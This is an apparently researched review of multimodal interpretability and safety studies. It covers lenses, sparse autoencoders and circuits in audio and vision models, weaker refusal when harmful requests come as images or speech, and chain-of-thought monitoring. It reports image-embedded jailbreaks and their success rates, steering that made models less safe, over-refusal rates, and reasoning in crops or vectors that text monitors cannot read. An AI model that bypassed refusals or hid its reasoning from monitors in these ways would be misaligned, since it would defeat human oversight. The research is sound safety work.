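In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model that takes sound, text and images. They gave it a recording and a written multiple-choice question, then searched the audio positions in the middle layers for the first token of each answer. Only 4–30% of audio positions carried a readable concept, so they recorded each answer's best rank at any position instead of its average across positions.

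Searching that many places will turn up some matches by chance. To control for this, Fan and colleagues kept the written question and answers identical and replaced the recording with an unrelated one or with silence. The readings changed with the sound from about an eighth of the way through the network, most clearly in the middle layers. The researchers also searched ten recordings for unrelated words such as "banana" and "umbrella". These words appeared in 0.12% of the places searched, compared with 1–34% for the correct concept.

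The most striking recording was paired with a question about which president was forced to resign. When asked to transcribe it, the model produced a few garbled words. Yet the lens returned "water" and "gate" at neighbouring audio positions, along with "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". The name can't have come from the printed answers, because they follow the audio, and audio positions can't draw on later text. Fan and colleagues interpret this as reasoning from the event to the person. But this is a single recording, and the words may have been spoken even though the model failed to transcribe them.

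Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model uses its audio activations. They blanked out the sound in recordings that the model needed to answer correctly, then copied in the audio activations from a run with the sound intact, across a band of layers. The copied activations influenced the answer until about the last fifth of the layers. This goes further than the LatentLens study, but they copied whole activations, so the result doesn't show that the particular concept the lens displayed influenced the answer.

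The logit lens gives less clear results on other models. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) also found sounds with the lens, but mainly in the models' last five layers. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Omni, described 60% of sounds correctly when they matched the picture but only 23% when they conflicted with it. The correct sounds were often present in its activations even when its answer left them out. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared the lens's output on speech with the transcript. At the best layer, 34% of the lens's tokens appeared in the transcript for Ultravox, but only 23% did for Qwen2-Audio, where the output was fragmented and multilingual.

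The mix of languages could make monitoring harder. In Fan and colleagues' recordings, 38.5% of the top words were Chinese even though the inputs were English. A monitor that searched these readings only for English danger words would miss their Chinese equivalents.

### Features from images and sound

A lens gives a few words for a whole activation, which may hold many features at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. In symbols, the standard version computes feature strengths z from an activation h and minimises a loss:

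z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

loss = ‖h − F z‖² + λ ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and F contains one direction per feature. The two terms of the loss are the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features. These formulas don't depend on words, so researchers can train the same network on activations from images.

However, a sparse autoencoder trained only on text can fail badly on images. In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one version on text and another on web pages that mix text and images, then tested both on mixed input. In Chameleon, a model that represents images as codes, the text-trained version activated 24,758 features on average, too many for a useful short description, while the version trained on mixed data activated 50. The text-trained version also rebuilt the activations less accurately than if it had output all zeros. It did better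 in LLaVA-NeXT, an adapter model, but still rebuilt activations less accurately than the mixed-data version. One plausible reason is that an adapter turns images into vectors a language model can already use, while Chameleon's image codes are new tokens that the text-trained version was not trained on.

Lou and colleagues then looked for features that respond to the same thing in both modalities. For each feature, they took the K text tokens and the K visual tokens that activated it most, paired them by rank, and averaged the cosine similarity of their activations:

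cross-modal weight = (1/K) × Σ cos(text activation i, visual activation i)

A feature for dogs should get a high weight if the word "dog" and a patch of fur have similar activations. A training example's score is the sum of the weights of its active features.

They used the scores to choose data for preference training of LLaVA-NeXT, starting from 40,000 examples. Training on the best-scoring 20% reached 108% of the full set's benchmark score. A simpler filter, which counted the features active on both text and image tokens, reached 115% with half the data. With Chameleon and a different dataset, training on 10% of the data reached 125%.

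These gains are real, but they are weak evidence that the features mean what the researchers hoped. The figures are the best results from several filtering levels. The score is a sum, so it favours examples that activate many features, and just counting active features also generally beat random selection. IFD, an existing filter that needs an extra trained model, performed about as well and had a slightly higher peak. The benchmark measured how well the model answered questions about pictures, so "alignment" here means better answers. It did not test refusals or hidden goals.

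Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, sorted features by modality directly. They scored each dimension of CLIP's image and text vectors over more than 10,000 captioned pictures:

R = average of |image value| / (|image value| + |text value|)

A score near 1 means a dimension responds mainly to images, and a score near 0 mainly to text. Dimensions more than one standard deviation above the mean counted as image-dominant, those more than one below it as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal. Image-dominant dimensions tended to respond to repeated patterns and colours, and text-dominant ones to moods and emotions.

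Removing the 426 image-dominant dimensions lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%. Removing 426 random dimensions lowered it to 75.7%, so sorting the dimensions by modality made little difference. Removing the text-dominant dimensions had a similarly small effect on text classification. The counts are also puzzling, because Yan and colleagues call cross-modal features the majority but list only 44 out of 1,024 in their removal test. Under the one-standard-deviation rule, a count that low would require nearly all the remaining dimensions to lie almost exactly one standard deviation from the mean.

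The difference between the groups was clearer in an attack on LLaVA-1.5. Yan and colleagues embedded harmful messages in harmless-looking pictures, which got past the model's defences 73% of the time. They then altered the pictures so that selected dimensions matched those of a harmless picture. The success rate fell to 25% when they matched text-dominant dimensions and to 63% when they matched the same number of image-dominant ones. Matching random dimensions lowered it to 54%. These results suggest that the harmful meaning was concentrated in the text-dominant dimensions. The method isn't a practical defence, because someone has to alter the attacker's picture first.

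The most practical result comes from speech recognition. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of two speech encoders, Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none, so they trained a simple classifier to find the features that predicted this mistake, then shifted those features in the opposite direction while Whisper ran. This cut false detections by 70%, with almost no increase in transcription errors.

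Aparin and colleagues also found that more than half of the features recurred when they repeated the training from a different random start. But Whisper's features didn't match HuBERT's, so a label worked out for one encoder is of little use for the other. Erasing a concept such as laughter or whispering required removing 19–27% of the features, so a single feature rarely contains a whole concept.

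### Putting names to features

Finding features is easier than working out what they stand for. A language model can label a text feature by summarising the passages that activate it most. Audio features are harder to label, according to *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), because compression obscures what a single token means and audio-understanding models are worse at describing patterns than language models are at summarising text. *AR&D* (2026) gets around this by captioning whole recordings that activate a feature and summarising the captions. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies the text-to-speech model CosyVoice3, first checks whether a feature's strongest activations come from text, audio or both, then labels the feature from that evidence.

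The labels can be wrong even for ordinary photographs. Sonia Joseph gives two examples in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*. When a neuron responded to the leaves in pictures of frogs, GPT-4 kept describing the frogs. A neuron for dogs in general can be labelled "Border Collie" if its strongest examples happen to be Border Collies. Joseph recommends looking at moderate activations as well as the strongest, and testing how the output changes when a feature is switched off.

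### Tracing circuits through Gemma 3

Circuit tracing includes such tests. In the study of Gemma 3 by Yang and colleagues, the transcoder that replaces each MLP takes the MLP's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), keeping only the 48 largest values

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The difference between TC(x) and the MLP's real output is the error:

e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

The next step is an attribution graph, which records how much each feature contributes to later ones on a single prompt. Because Yang and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the other nonlinear steps, each contribution is a simple product:

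contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight from feature s to feature t combines what s adds to the activation, how the frozen network passes that on, and what t responds to. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Mars" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Mars" feature's input. A feature's input before ReLU is the sum of all the contributions that reach it.

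The error e(x) gets its own node in the graph, so the sums remain correct. But an error node has no meaning, and any influence passing through it remains unexplained. To keep the graph manageable, Yang and colleagues added features only until they covered 80% of the total influence. That usually left fewer than 2,000 features for the experts to group.

They tested one circuit by asking the model to complete "This is the planet" for pictures of Mars and Earth. On the Mars picture, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones from the Earth circuit. Later features and the final answer switched to Earth, which is good evidence that these features influence the answer. However, they ran all such tests on the version with transcoders in place of MLPs, and the original model could respond differently wherever the transcoders are inaccurate. They also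 judged the results by inspection rather than measuring a success rate over many pictures.

A second case was a mistake that vision-language models often make. Given a picture of a hand with six fingers, Gemma 3 answered "5", and its score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as "1" or "7". The graph contained a direct route from the image to the answer through features for a hand and for the number five. Yang and colleagues found no feature for six fingers, although in other pictures they had found features that respond to groups of three objects. The model seems to have recognised a hand and produced the usual number without counting.

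The graph does not show why the sixth finger was lost. The image encoder may not have represented it clearly, or the language model may have ignored it. A feature for six could also be missing from the graph because the transcoder never learned one or because the 80% limit excluded it. If the encoder lost the finger, changing features in the language model may not help, because the information never reached that model.

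In their examples, Yang and colleagues found features that combined a visual and a verbal concept only from about layer 20 of 34 onward. Earlier features mostly belonged to one modality. For example, a picture of Mars activated visual features for rockets and space shuttles before the network reached the word. However, features for numerals seemed to respond to pictures of digits even in lower layers.

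This may be compatible with the finding by Krojer and colleagues that visual tokens match fitting words from the first layer, because a visual token can lie close to a word's activation without any single feature responding to both. They also found that early visual tokens were closest to word activations from the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, so text may need several layers to reach the form that images have at the start. Text and images could then resemble each other early on while the network combines them only later. This would fit the separate circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found, although the studies used different models and nobody has compared the methods on the same one.

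### What an explanation costs

Yang and colleagues report these costs, where an H100 is an Nvidia chip common in data centres:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training the transcoders | about 60 hours on 8 H100s |
| Computing one attribution graph | 20 minutes on one H100 |
| Collecting examples for the roughly 1,000 features in one graph | 20 H100-hours |
| Showing where the encoder attended in 28,000 images | about 2 hours on one H100 and 2 terabytes of storage |
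| Grouping and labelling features | expert labour for each circuit |

Training happens once, but researchers need examples and labels for every new graph. Both take more work for images because images contain fewer useful examples. A paragraph of a few hundred tokens can provide hundreds of examples, since each word in its context may show what a feature responds to. An image adds 256 tokens, but a researcher may learn no more about a feature from all the tokens in a typical image than from a single word.

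To save time, Yang and colleagues examined only the features that appeared in a graph and added 20–100 related pictures from the internet. Thirty photographs of sea otters made the features in an otter graph much easier to interpret. But these added pictures can also mislead, because a feature that responds to any wet, furry animal will look like an otter feature if the researcher checks mostly otter pictures. One feature active on the otter picture did turn out to represent sea lions.

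The method has other limits. The maps of where the encoder attended often didn't show the relevant part of the picture. In arithmetic on images, the researchers couldn't tell the features that performed a calculation from those that represented its result. The graphs also contained many near-duplicate visual features, possibly because each transcoder covers only one layer and the same feature reappears in the next. This problem isn't specific to images, since Barez and colleagues list duplicates among the general failures of sparse autoencoders, along with features that never activate and features that change between training runs. All the circuits come from a single small model, whose encoder and attention scheme may have complicated the results.

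The activations of a multimodal model are not always harder to break into features. Yang and colleagues trained transcoders on text alone and on text with images, and found that the fraction of variance unexplained (the squared error divided by the variance of the MLP's output) was lower with images at every layer, with the largest difference in the middle layers. But each transcoder was tested on the kind of data it had trained on, and image activations may be easier to reconstruct because many patches resemble one another.

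Lou and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they tested their versions of the sparse autoencoder on the same input. The version trained on mixed data had 38% of the text-trained version's error on multimodal models and 51% on language models. Training on images apparently improved the autoencoder even for the underlying language model. Neither study measured how easily people could understand the features, which is where most of the extra difficulty arises.

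### Whether to succeed on text first

Researchers have disagreed about whether this work deserves priority. Joseph (2024) argued in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, an Alignment Forum post written in collaboration with Neel Nanda, that interpretability should keep pace with multimodal models. A commenter objected that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, including text, so the main obstacle was showing that it could work at all. The commenter saw little reason to expect a method that solved the problem for text to fail on images. They still considered work on other modalities a reasonable way to diversify research, and objected mainly to calling it crucial.

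Joseph replied that text may be the special case. People have already divided the world into words, so a researcher who studies a language model starts with a ready-made list of concepts. Images have no such list, and future systems may take in data from sensors for which people have no vocabulary. Methods that can handle unnamed concepts might therefore be more general. Another commenter argued that image models are small for what they can do, so it is easier to learn how to interpret a capable network by studying them.

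The lens results partly support Joseph, since the logit lens, a standard tool for text, missed most of what LatentLens found in images. A safety team that had perfected the logit lens on text could have applied it to images and wrongly concluded that the content it missed wasn't there. But LatentLens, like nearly all the methods here, still describes images in words, so these methods haven't shown that anyone can interpret a concept that has no name.

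The objection about usefulness has weakened only slightly since 2024. Aparin and colleagues corrected a real fault in Whisper, but a speech encoder is much simpler than the models that worry safety researchers. Lou and colleagues' filter did about as well as an existing one. Yang and colleagues found a likely cause of the six-finger error, but they say their method takes so much human work that it is hard to use for improving a model.

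## Why safety training in text carries over only partly to images and sound

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly with written examples, because harmful images and recordings are harder to collect. In an adapter model, the language model usually learned to refuse before it received any images. Developers then rely on the model to refuse the same request when it arrives as a picture or a recording, but the model does so unreliably.

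Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, measured the loss for images. They selected 972 requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public safety benchmark in which each request has a text-only version and a version that combines text with an image. These are the refusal rates for harmful requests, in percent:

| Model | Text only | Text and image | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
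| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

The refusal rate fell by an average of 31.61 percentage points across the four open models. The paper writes this figure with a percent sign, but it is a difference between two rates. In relative terms, the open models lost more than half of their refusals, and the two commercial models lost just under a third.

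A picture may convey a request less clearly than a sentence, but failure to recognize the harm explains little of the fall in refusals among the four open models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini read these models' answers to harmful image requests they hadn't refused, and it found that 83–98% of the answers dealt at least partly with the harmful request. A model can hardly supply what a request asks for without having understood it. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the text and image versions of each harmful request, and the two judged 97% and 98% of the pairs, respectively, to have the same intent. This evidence is weaker because the judges saw only the written part of the image version, and in some of the published examples the harmful part is in the picture.

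The exact sizes are less certain. A refusal rate of 0.62% would mean about 6 refusals across all 972 image requests, but later in the paper, LLaVA without any added defence refuses 25.39% of 772 of these requests, or about 196. The paper does not explain the difference. Other measurements agree on the direction. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three reasoning models with written safety guidance in the prompt, and all three gave harmful answers more often when the harmful instruction was in an image, by 14 to 51.5 percentage points.

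### A shift along the refusal direction

A refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

d = r / ‖r‖

Dividing r by its length gives a direction d of length 1. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) computes d separately for each layer, from typed requests, at the last token of the prompt. It uses only the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. For any new activation h, the dot product h · d measures how far h lies along d.

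Suppose that harmless text lies at 0, harmful text at 4, and the model refuses anything above 2. Now suppose that the presence of an image moves every activation by the same amount, whatever the image shows:

| Input | Harmless | Harmful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 4 | refuses only the harmful request |
| Image, shift of +3 | 3 | 7 | refuses both |
| Image, shift of −3 | −3 | 1 | answers both |
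| Image, shift subtracted | 0 | 4 | refuses only the harmful request |

As with the dog probe trained on text, the two kinds of request stay as far apart as before, but the shift moves both to the same side of the fixed threshold.

Such a shift is likely because prompts with images share many features, including hundreds of visual tokens, so their activations differ on average from those of typed prompts. Unless that average difference is exactly perpendicular to the refusal direction, it includes some shift along that direction. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) gave an early version of this account. Correcting the activations while the model ran reduced LLaVA-7B's unsafe answers from 61.53% to as little as 3.15%.

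D'Incà and colleagues found a shift towards refusal. In Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, activations for safe and unsafe pictures both lay far along the refusal direction. This ruined a simple form of steering that amplifies whatever component an activation already has:

new h = h + α (h · d) d

where α sets the strength. At one layer, this made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of safe pictures.

To estimate the shift, they ran randomly coloured images through the model, averaged the activations, and subtracted that average from every later activation. After this step, called centring, the activations for unsafe pictures moved towards those for refused texts, and the activations for safe pictures moved towards those for accepted texts. The full method then steers only activations that still point towards refusal, using a strength and a layer chosen without any harmful images.

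They tested it by asking five models to caption pictures. The method raised refusals of unsafe pictures from 0.2–22.9% to 43.3–78.5%, depending on the model, while refusals of safe pictures stayed at or below 10.3%. Without centring, one of the models, Molmo2, refused 97.1% of unsafe pictures and 99.2% of safe ones, much like the +3 row above. The method also worked on video, though unevenly, raising refusals from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. It lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a general test of image understanding from 50.8% to 38.2%. Captioning is a debatable test, because describing an unpleasant picture isn't always wrong.

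The one-dimensional example is incomplete, because a shift of +3 should have made these models refuse nearly everything, yet before any steering they refused at most 0.5% of safe pictures. The shift seems to have caused far more errors in the steering method than in the models' own refusals, so the threshold probably differs between text and images too.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the two thresholds separately. They took 20 harmless inputs of each kind, pushed their activations along the text-derived direction, and found the smallest push that turned each answer into a refusal. They used the median push as the boundary for that kind of input. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.56% of harmful text requests lay beyond the text boundary, but only 42.59% of harmful image requests lay beyond the image boundary. In LLaVA, the shares were 31.89% for text and zero for images.

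They also pushed 50 harmless image requests per model in different directions by the same amount. The models refused 68–92% of them when pushed towards refusal, compared with at most 8% when pushed the opposite way and at most 18% when pushed at a right angle. This is good causal evidence that the refusal mechanism learned from text still works when an image is present, and that harmful images often fail to trigger it. The procedure supports only a shared direction between modalities, although the paper sometimes describes the boundary as shared too.

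Harmful image requests also lay much closer to harmless ones than they did in text. A constant shift can't produce this, because it moves both equally. If images put harmless requests at −3 and harmful ones at −2, subtracting a shift of −3 gives 0 and 1, and the model still answers both. This may be one reason D'Incà and colleagues' steering still missed between a fifth and more than half of the unsafe pictures.

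MMAligner, the method that gives Zhang and colleagues' paper its name, therefore retrains the model to move harmful image requests across the boundary. Let δ be a request's position along the refusal direction minus the boundary, so that δ is negative while the request is still on the wrong side. The training loss for harmful requests is

λ₁ · softplus(−δ) + λ₂ · max(0, δ)²

Softplus is a smooth function, used here so that it is large when δ is well below zero and shrinks towards zero as δ rises above zero. The second term discourages pushing a request far beyond the boundary, which would damage the model's general abilities. A separate loss keeps activations for harmless image requests where they were.

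With 200 training pairs, average refusals on the other 772 harmful requests reached 99.81%, and scores on a general image benchmark fell by about one percentage point. On SaLAD, a set of everyday situations not used in training, refusals rose from 23.75% to 75%. These refusal rates are somewhat generous, because the judge was told to count an answer as a refusal if it merely described the picture, and LLaVA-NeXT's published answers after training do that. As its developers acknowledge, the method can only reactivate refusals that the language model learned from text, so it doesn't cover harms that exist only in images.

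### Speech

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two open audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. They turned harmful written questions into speech and paired each with a harmless question in similar words. For example, they paired a question about how to make a fake bank statement with one about how to obtain an official one. In two-dimensional plots of Qwen2-Audio's activations, written harmful and harmless questions overlapped in early layers and separated in the middle ones, while spoken ones were separate from the early layers onward.

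Steering with vectors computed from speech made Qwen2-Audio much less safe, although clear separation ought to help with steering. The first vector was the mean activation on harmless questions minus the mean on harmful ones, and adding it raised harmful answers from 51.6% to 84.0%. This is weak evidence against steering, because the vector is the refusal direction reversed, so adding it should make a harmful question look harmless. The second vector was the mean on harmful questions the model refused minus the mean on those it answered. This vector points towards refusal, but adding it still raised harmful answers to 90.8%. Both vectors also made Kimi-Audio less safe.

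Lin and colleagues conclude that speech activations have no usable space for steering. The second vector did fail, but their explanation for the failure is weakly supported because they infer it from t-SNE plots, which distort the distances between groups.

A vector derived from text worked much better. They added the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to the written instruction that accompanied each harmful recording, then subtracted the mean activation without the sentence from the mean with it. Because the recordings are the same in both averages, any constant shift caused by speech cancels out. They also removed the part of the vector that overlapped with normal variation among harmless recordings:

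final v = v − U Uᵀ v

where the columns of U are the ten directions in which activations for harmless recordings vary most. Leaving this step out made the model refuse more harmless questions.

Harmful answers fell from 51.6% to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% in Kimi-Audio. To check for excessive refusals, Lin and colleagues averaged the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless questions not refused. This score rose from 70.2% to 80.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio. On a second set of spoken questions, Qwen2-Audio's score stayed at about 85%. One written safety instruction did worse on the same measure. It raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmful questions from 62.0% to 90.0%, but also raised its refusals of the harmless counterparts from 21.6% to 63.6%.

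### When the harm is in the combination

So far the request has been harmful in itself, whether typed, pictured or spoken. A harmless image and a harmless sentence can also make a harmful request together. Suppose someone asks a model to make a card for a family that has just moved in, using one photograph and one sentence:

| Photograph | "This is where you belong" | "This is not where you belong" |
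|---|---|---|
| The local school | friendly | hostile |
| A rubbish tip | hostile | friendly |

The two photographs and two sentences are each harmless on their own. Suppose a safety check scores the photograph and the sentence separately, adds the scores, and refuses if the total exceeds a threshold. The two hostile cards together use each photograph and each sentence once, and so do the two friendly cards, so both pairs have the same combined score. The check therefore can't refuse both hostile cards and allow both friendly ones. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, and a model has to relate the photograph to the sentence before it can judge the request.

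Two recent datasets address such cases. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the harm arises only from the combination of modalities. It also proposes training that rewards a model for finding and connecting the evidence in each modality, as well as for reaching the right verdict. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) provides 10,115 pairs of training examples. Each pair asks the same question about two different images, one of which makes the question unsafe.

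Earlier benchmarks hid this problem. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a judge model to rate requests from four of them with and without their images. Nearly every request rated harmful with its image was also rated harmful without it, so a model could pass by reading only the text. On such benchmarks, safety training on text did about as well as training on images and text together.

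They then built a test of 2,241 requests with harmless wording, in which the image reveals the harm. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, refused or gave a warning in only 21% of cases. Here the two kinds of training gave different results:

| Model | No added training | Text only | Images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.60% | 13.99% | 21.26% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 13.77% | 67.42% | 78.39% |

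Training on text alone gave Qwen2-VL most of the improvement, even though the test requests were worded harmlessly. Part of this improvement may be general caution, because every request in the test is harmful despite its wording, and a model that warned about everything would get a perfect score. Hu and colleagues also found that the text-trained version did worse than the original Qwen2-VL on all four general tests of image understanding.

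### How much text training achieves

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, offer stronger evidence of transfer. They tested ten models on 472 harmful requests, varying the words and the picture independently. When the words were harmful, adding a harmful picture changed the refusal rate by five percentage points or less for seven of the ten models. Models mostly refuse these requests in text, so the result is weak evidence about borderline cases.

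The results varied far more when the words were neutral and only the picture showed a harmful activity. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% in GLM-4.1V to 93.4% in Qwen3.5. Every model refused more often when the picture contained harmful writing, so the models probably read the writing and applied what they had learned from text.

Li and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible for refusals. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests and measured whether the opening words of a refusal became less likely. After each round, they silenced the neurons they had found and searched again, because other neurons can compensate. In three rounds with harmful text, they found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. Silencing these neurons reduced refusals of harmful written requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals when only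 the picture was harmful by 20 points. The neurons that produce refusals for text therefore also contribute to refusals for pictures.

The same search with harmful pictures found between zero and nine neurons per model, and silencing them had no consistent effect on new pictures. The pattern also held in models whose developers describe them as natively multimodal, including Gemma 4. Li and colleagues conclude that refusals of harmful pictures depend on activity spread across many neurons. They add that refusing harmful text involves about five directions in activation space and refusing harmful pictures at least 50. This comparison is weaker because removing five text directions from Qwen2.5-VL lowered refusals by only five points, and removing 100 lowered them by seven, so the method may have missed most of what makes the model refuse text.

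In their view, closing the gap will probably require safety training applied directly to visual representations. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest an easier solution, since 200 examples were enough to connect image requests to the refusals learned from text. Both can be right, because everything in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark can also be put into words, so the language model had probably already learned to refuse much of it. For harms that can only be seen, the model has no learned refusals to reactivate. Requests that are harmful only because of how the image and text combine may fall in between. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activation patterns taken from harmful text can improve safety when an image makes harmless wording harmful.

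Testing only in text can also hide damage from later training. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports on a model trained on harmful examples that combined images and text. After this training, a judge's misalignment score for the model's answers rose from nearly zero to about 71 on questions with images, but only to 41 on text-only questions.

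## Reasoning in images and hidden states, and what a monitor can read

So far, the tests of safety training have judged models by their answers. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers more to check. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads this reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, so that software can block the answer or a person can review it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that misbehaving models often state their intentions in the chain, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Multimodal models can do part of their reasoning in images or vectors, where a text-based monitor can detect much less.

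### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Within a single pass through a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It returns to the first layer only when the model writes a token, which becomes input for the next pass. Suppose each layer in the 34-layer version of Gemma 3 could carry out one step of a calculation. A calculation of 100 steps, each depending on the one before, would need at least three passes, and the model would have to write tokens to carry the intermediate results from one pass to the next. If a task is hard enough, the model must therefore do some of its reasoning in its chain of thought.

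People can usually read that reasoning because models learned to write from human text. But the words may not keep their ordinary meaning, and a model may not need to write down the incriminating part of a plan. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms probably require difficult reasoning, especially harms that depend on planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave the question open.

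Models also tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. This helps monitors too, but it is less dependable, because a model might stop once it learns that someone reads its chain of thought, or once training rewards short chains.

Fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent frontier models reason well enough without a chain of thought to cast doubt on the future of monitoring. The paper distinguishes three ways in which monitoring fails: the chain omits relevant information, the chain contains it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from a clear chain. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive ways to detect the first two failures by measuring what it calls coverage and legibility.

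### Four ways of reasoning outside text

The smallest departure from reasoning in text is a tool that crops and enlarges part of a picture. The model writes the coordinates of a box, ordinary software cuts out that region, and the model receives the crop as extra visual tokens. OpenAI called this "thinking with images" when it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. A monitor can read the coordinates, look at the same crop and compare it with the sentences that follow, but it can't see what information the model took from the crop.

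A model that can generate images may instead draw its own intermediate picture, such as a bird's-eye view of a room, and then continue in words. Anyone can look at the picture, but the accompanying text may be a poor guide to how the model used it. For *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026), another model wrote the training examples after receiving the correct answer and the finished pictures. It was instructed to write as if it had generated the pictures while reasoning, and to withhold the answer until the last block of text. A model trained on these examples learns to imitate an account of working out the answer, written by a model that had already been given it.

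The third way uses continuous vectors. The model produces a marker that switches off word generation, then feeds its final-layer activation back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps (typically 6 to 12) before it resumes writing. Hard tasks normally force a model to write because it needs words to carry information from its last layer back to its first. Here the vectors carry that information instead, so a monitor receives only rows of numbers for those steps.

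Researchers can still examine these vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares them with written reasoning and alters them to see whether the output changes predictably. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate latent reasoning into text, but someone would then have to check the translation.

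A video model can produce a solution as video, for example by generating frames in which a ball rolls through a maze. A monitor can check the frames to confirm that the ball never passes through a wall, but the frames don't show why the model chose that route. The same problem affects world models that decode their predictions into video.

An automated monitor for pictures or video also has to understand what it sees. *MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick the one description of a three-step chain of events that fitted an image or video. On the multi-step image questions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 47.8% and humans scored 79.8%. On hard questions about long videos, the best model scored 39.7% and humans 92.1%. These models date from 2025, so the figures don't describe current limits. Five models also scored exactly 0% on the most difficult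 videos, which is odd because guessing among five options should give about 20%.

Developers' specifications don't show which of today's leading models reason in these ways. A model that returns only text, like Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, could still crop images or pass vectors between steps before it answers. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers use new models' system cards to report monitorability results and any decision to use an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought. The continuous-vector models in the tests below are research systems with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

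### Corrupting the words and corrupting the crops

If a model relies on a reasoning step, corrupting that step should change its answers. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tried this on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that crop images. In one condition, GPT-4o inserted mistakes into the written steps while the crops stayed the same. In the other, the words stayed the same and the researchers replaced each crop with a region that barely overlapped it. They measured

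effect = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it

on two benchmarks that ask about small details in high-resolution pictures. The effects, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Benchmark | Wrong words | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |

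All four effects of wrong words were statistically significant, and none of the effects of wrong crops were. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The researchers kept the sentences the model had written after looking at the original crop. If the crop had shown a red umbrella and the model had written "the umbrella is red", replacing the crop afterwards would have left that information in the text. The model could also still see the full picture. The experiment shows that the final answer barely depends on the crop directly, but the crop may still have influenced what the model wrote before answering.

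The crops were often poor. GPT-4o judged whether they supported the model's answer, and separately tried to answer the question from the crops alone. On V* Bench, DeepEyes's crops supported its answer in 50% of cases and were enough for GPT-4o to answer correctly in 59%. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figures were 26% and 41%. A reviewer who assumed the crops showed the basis for the answer would often be wrong.

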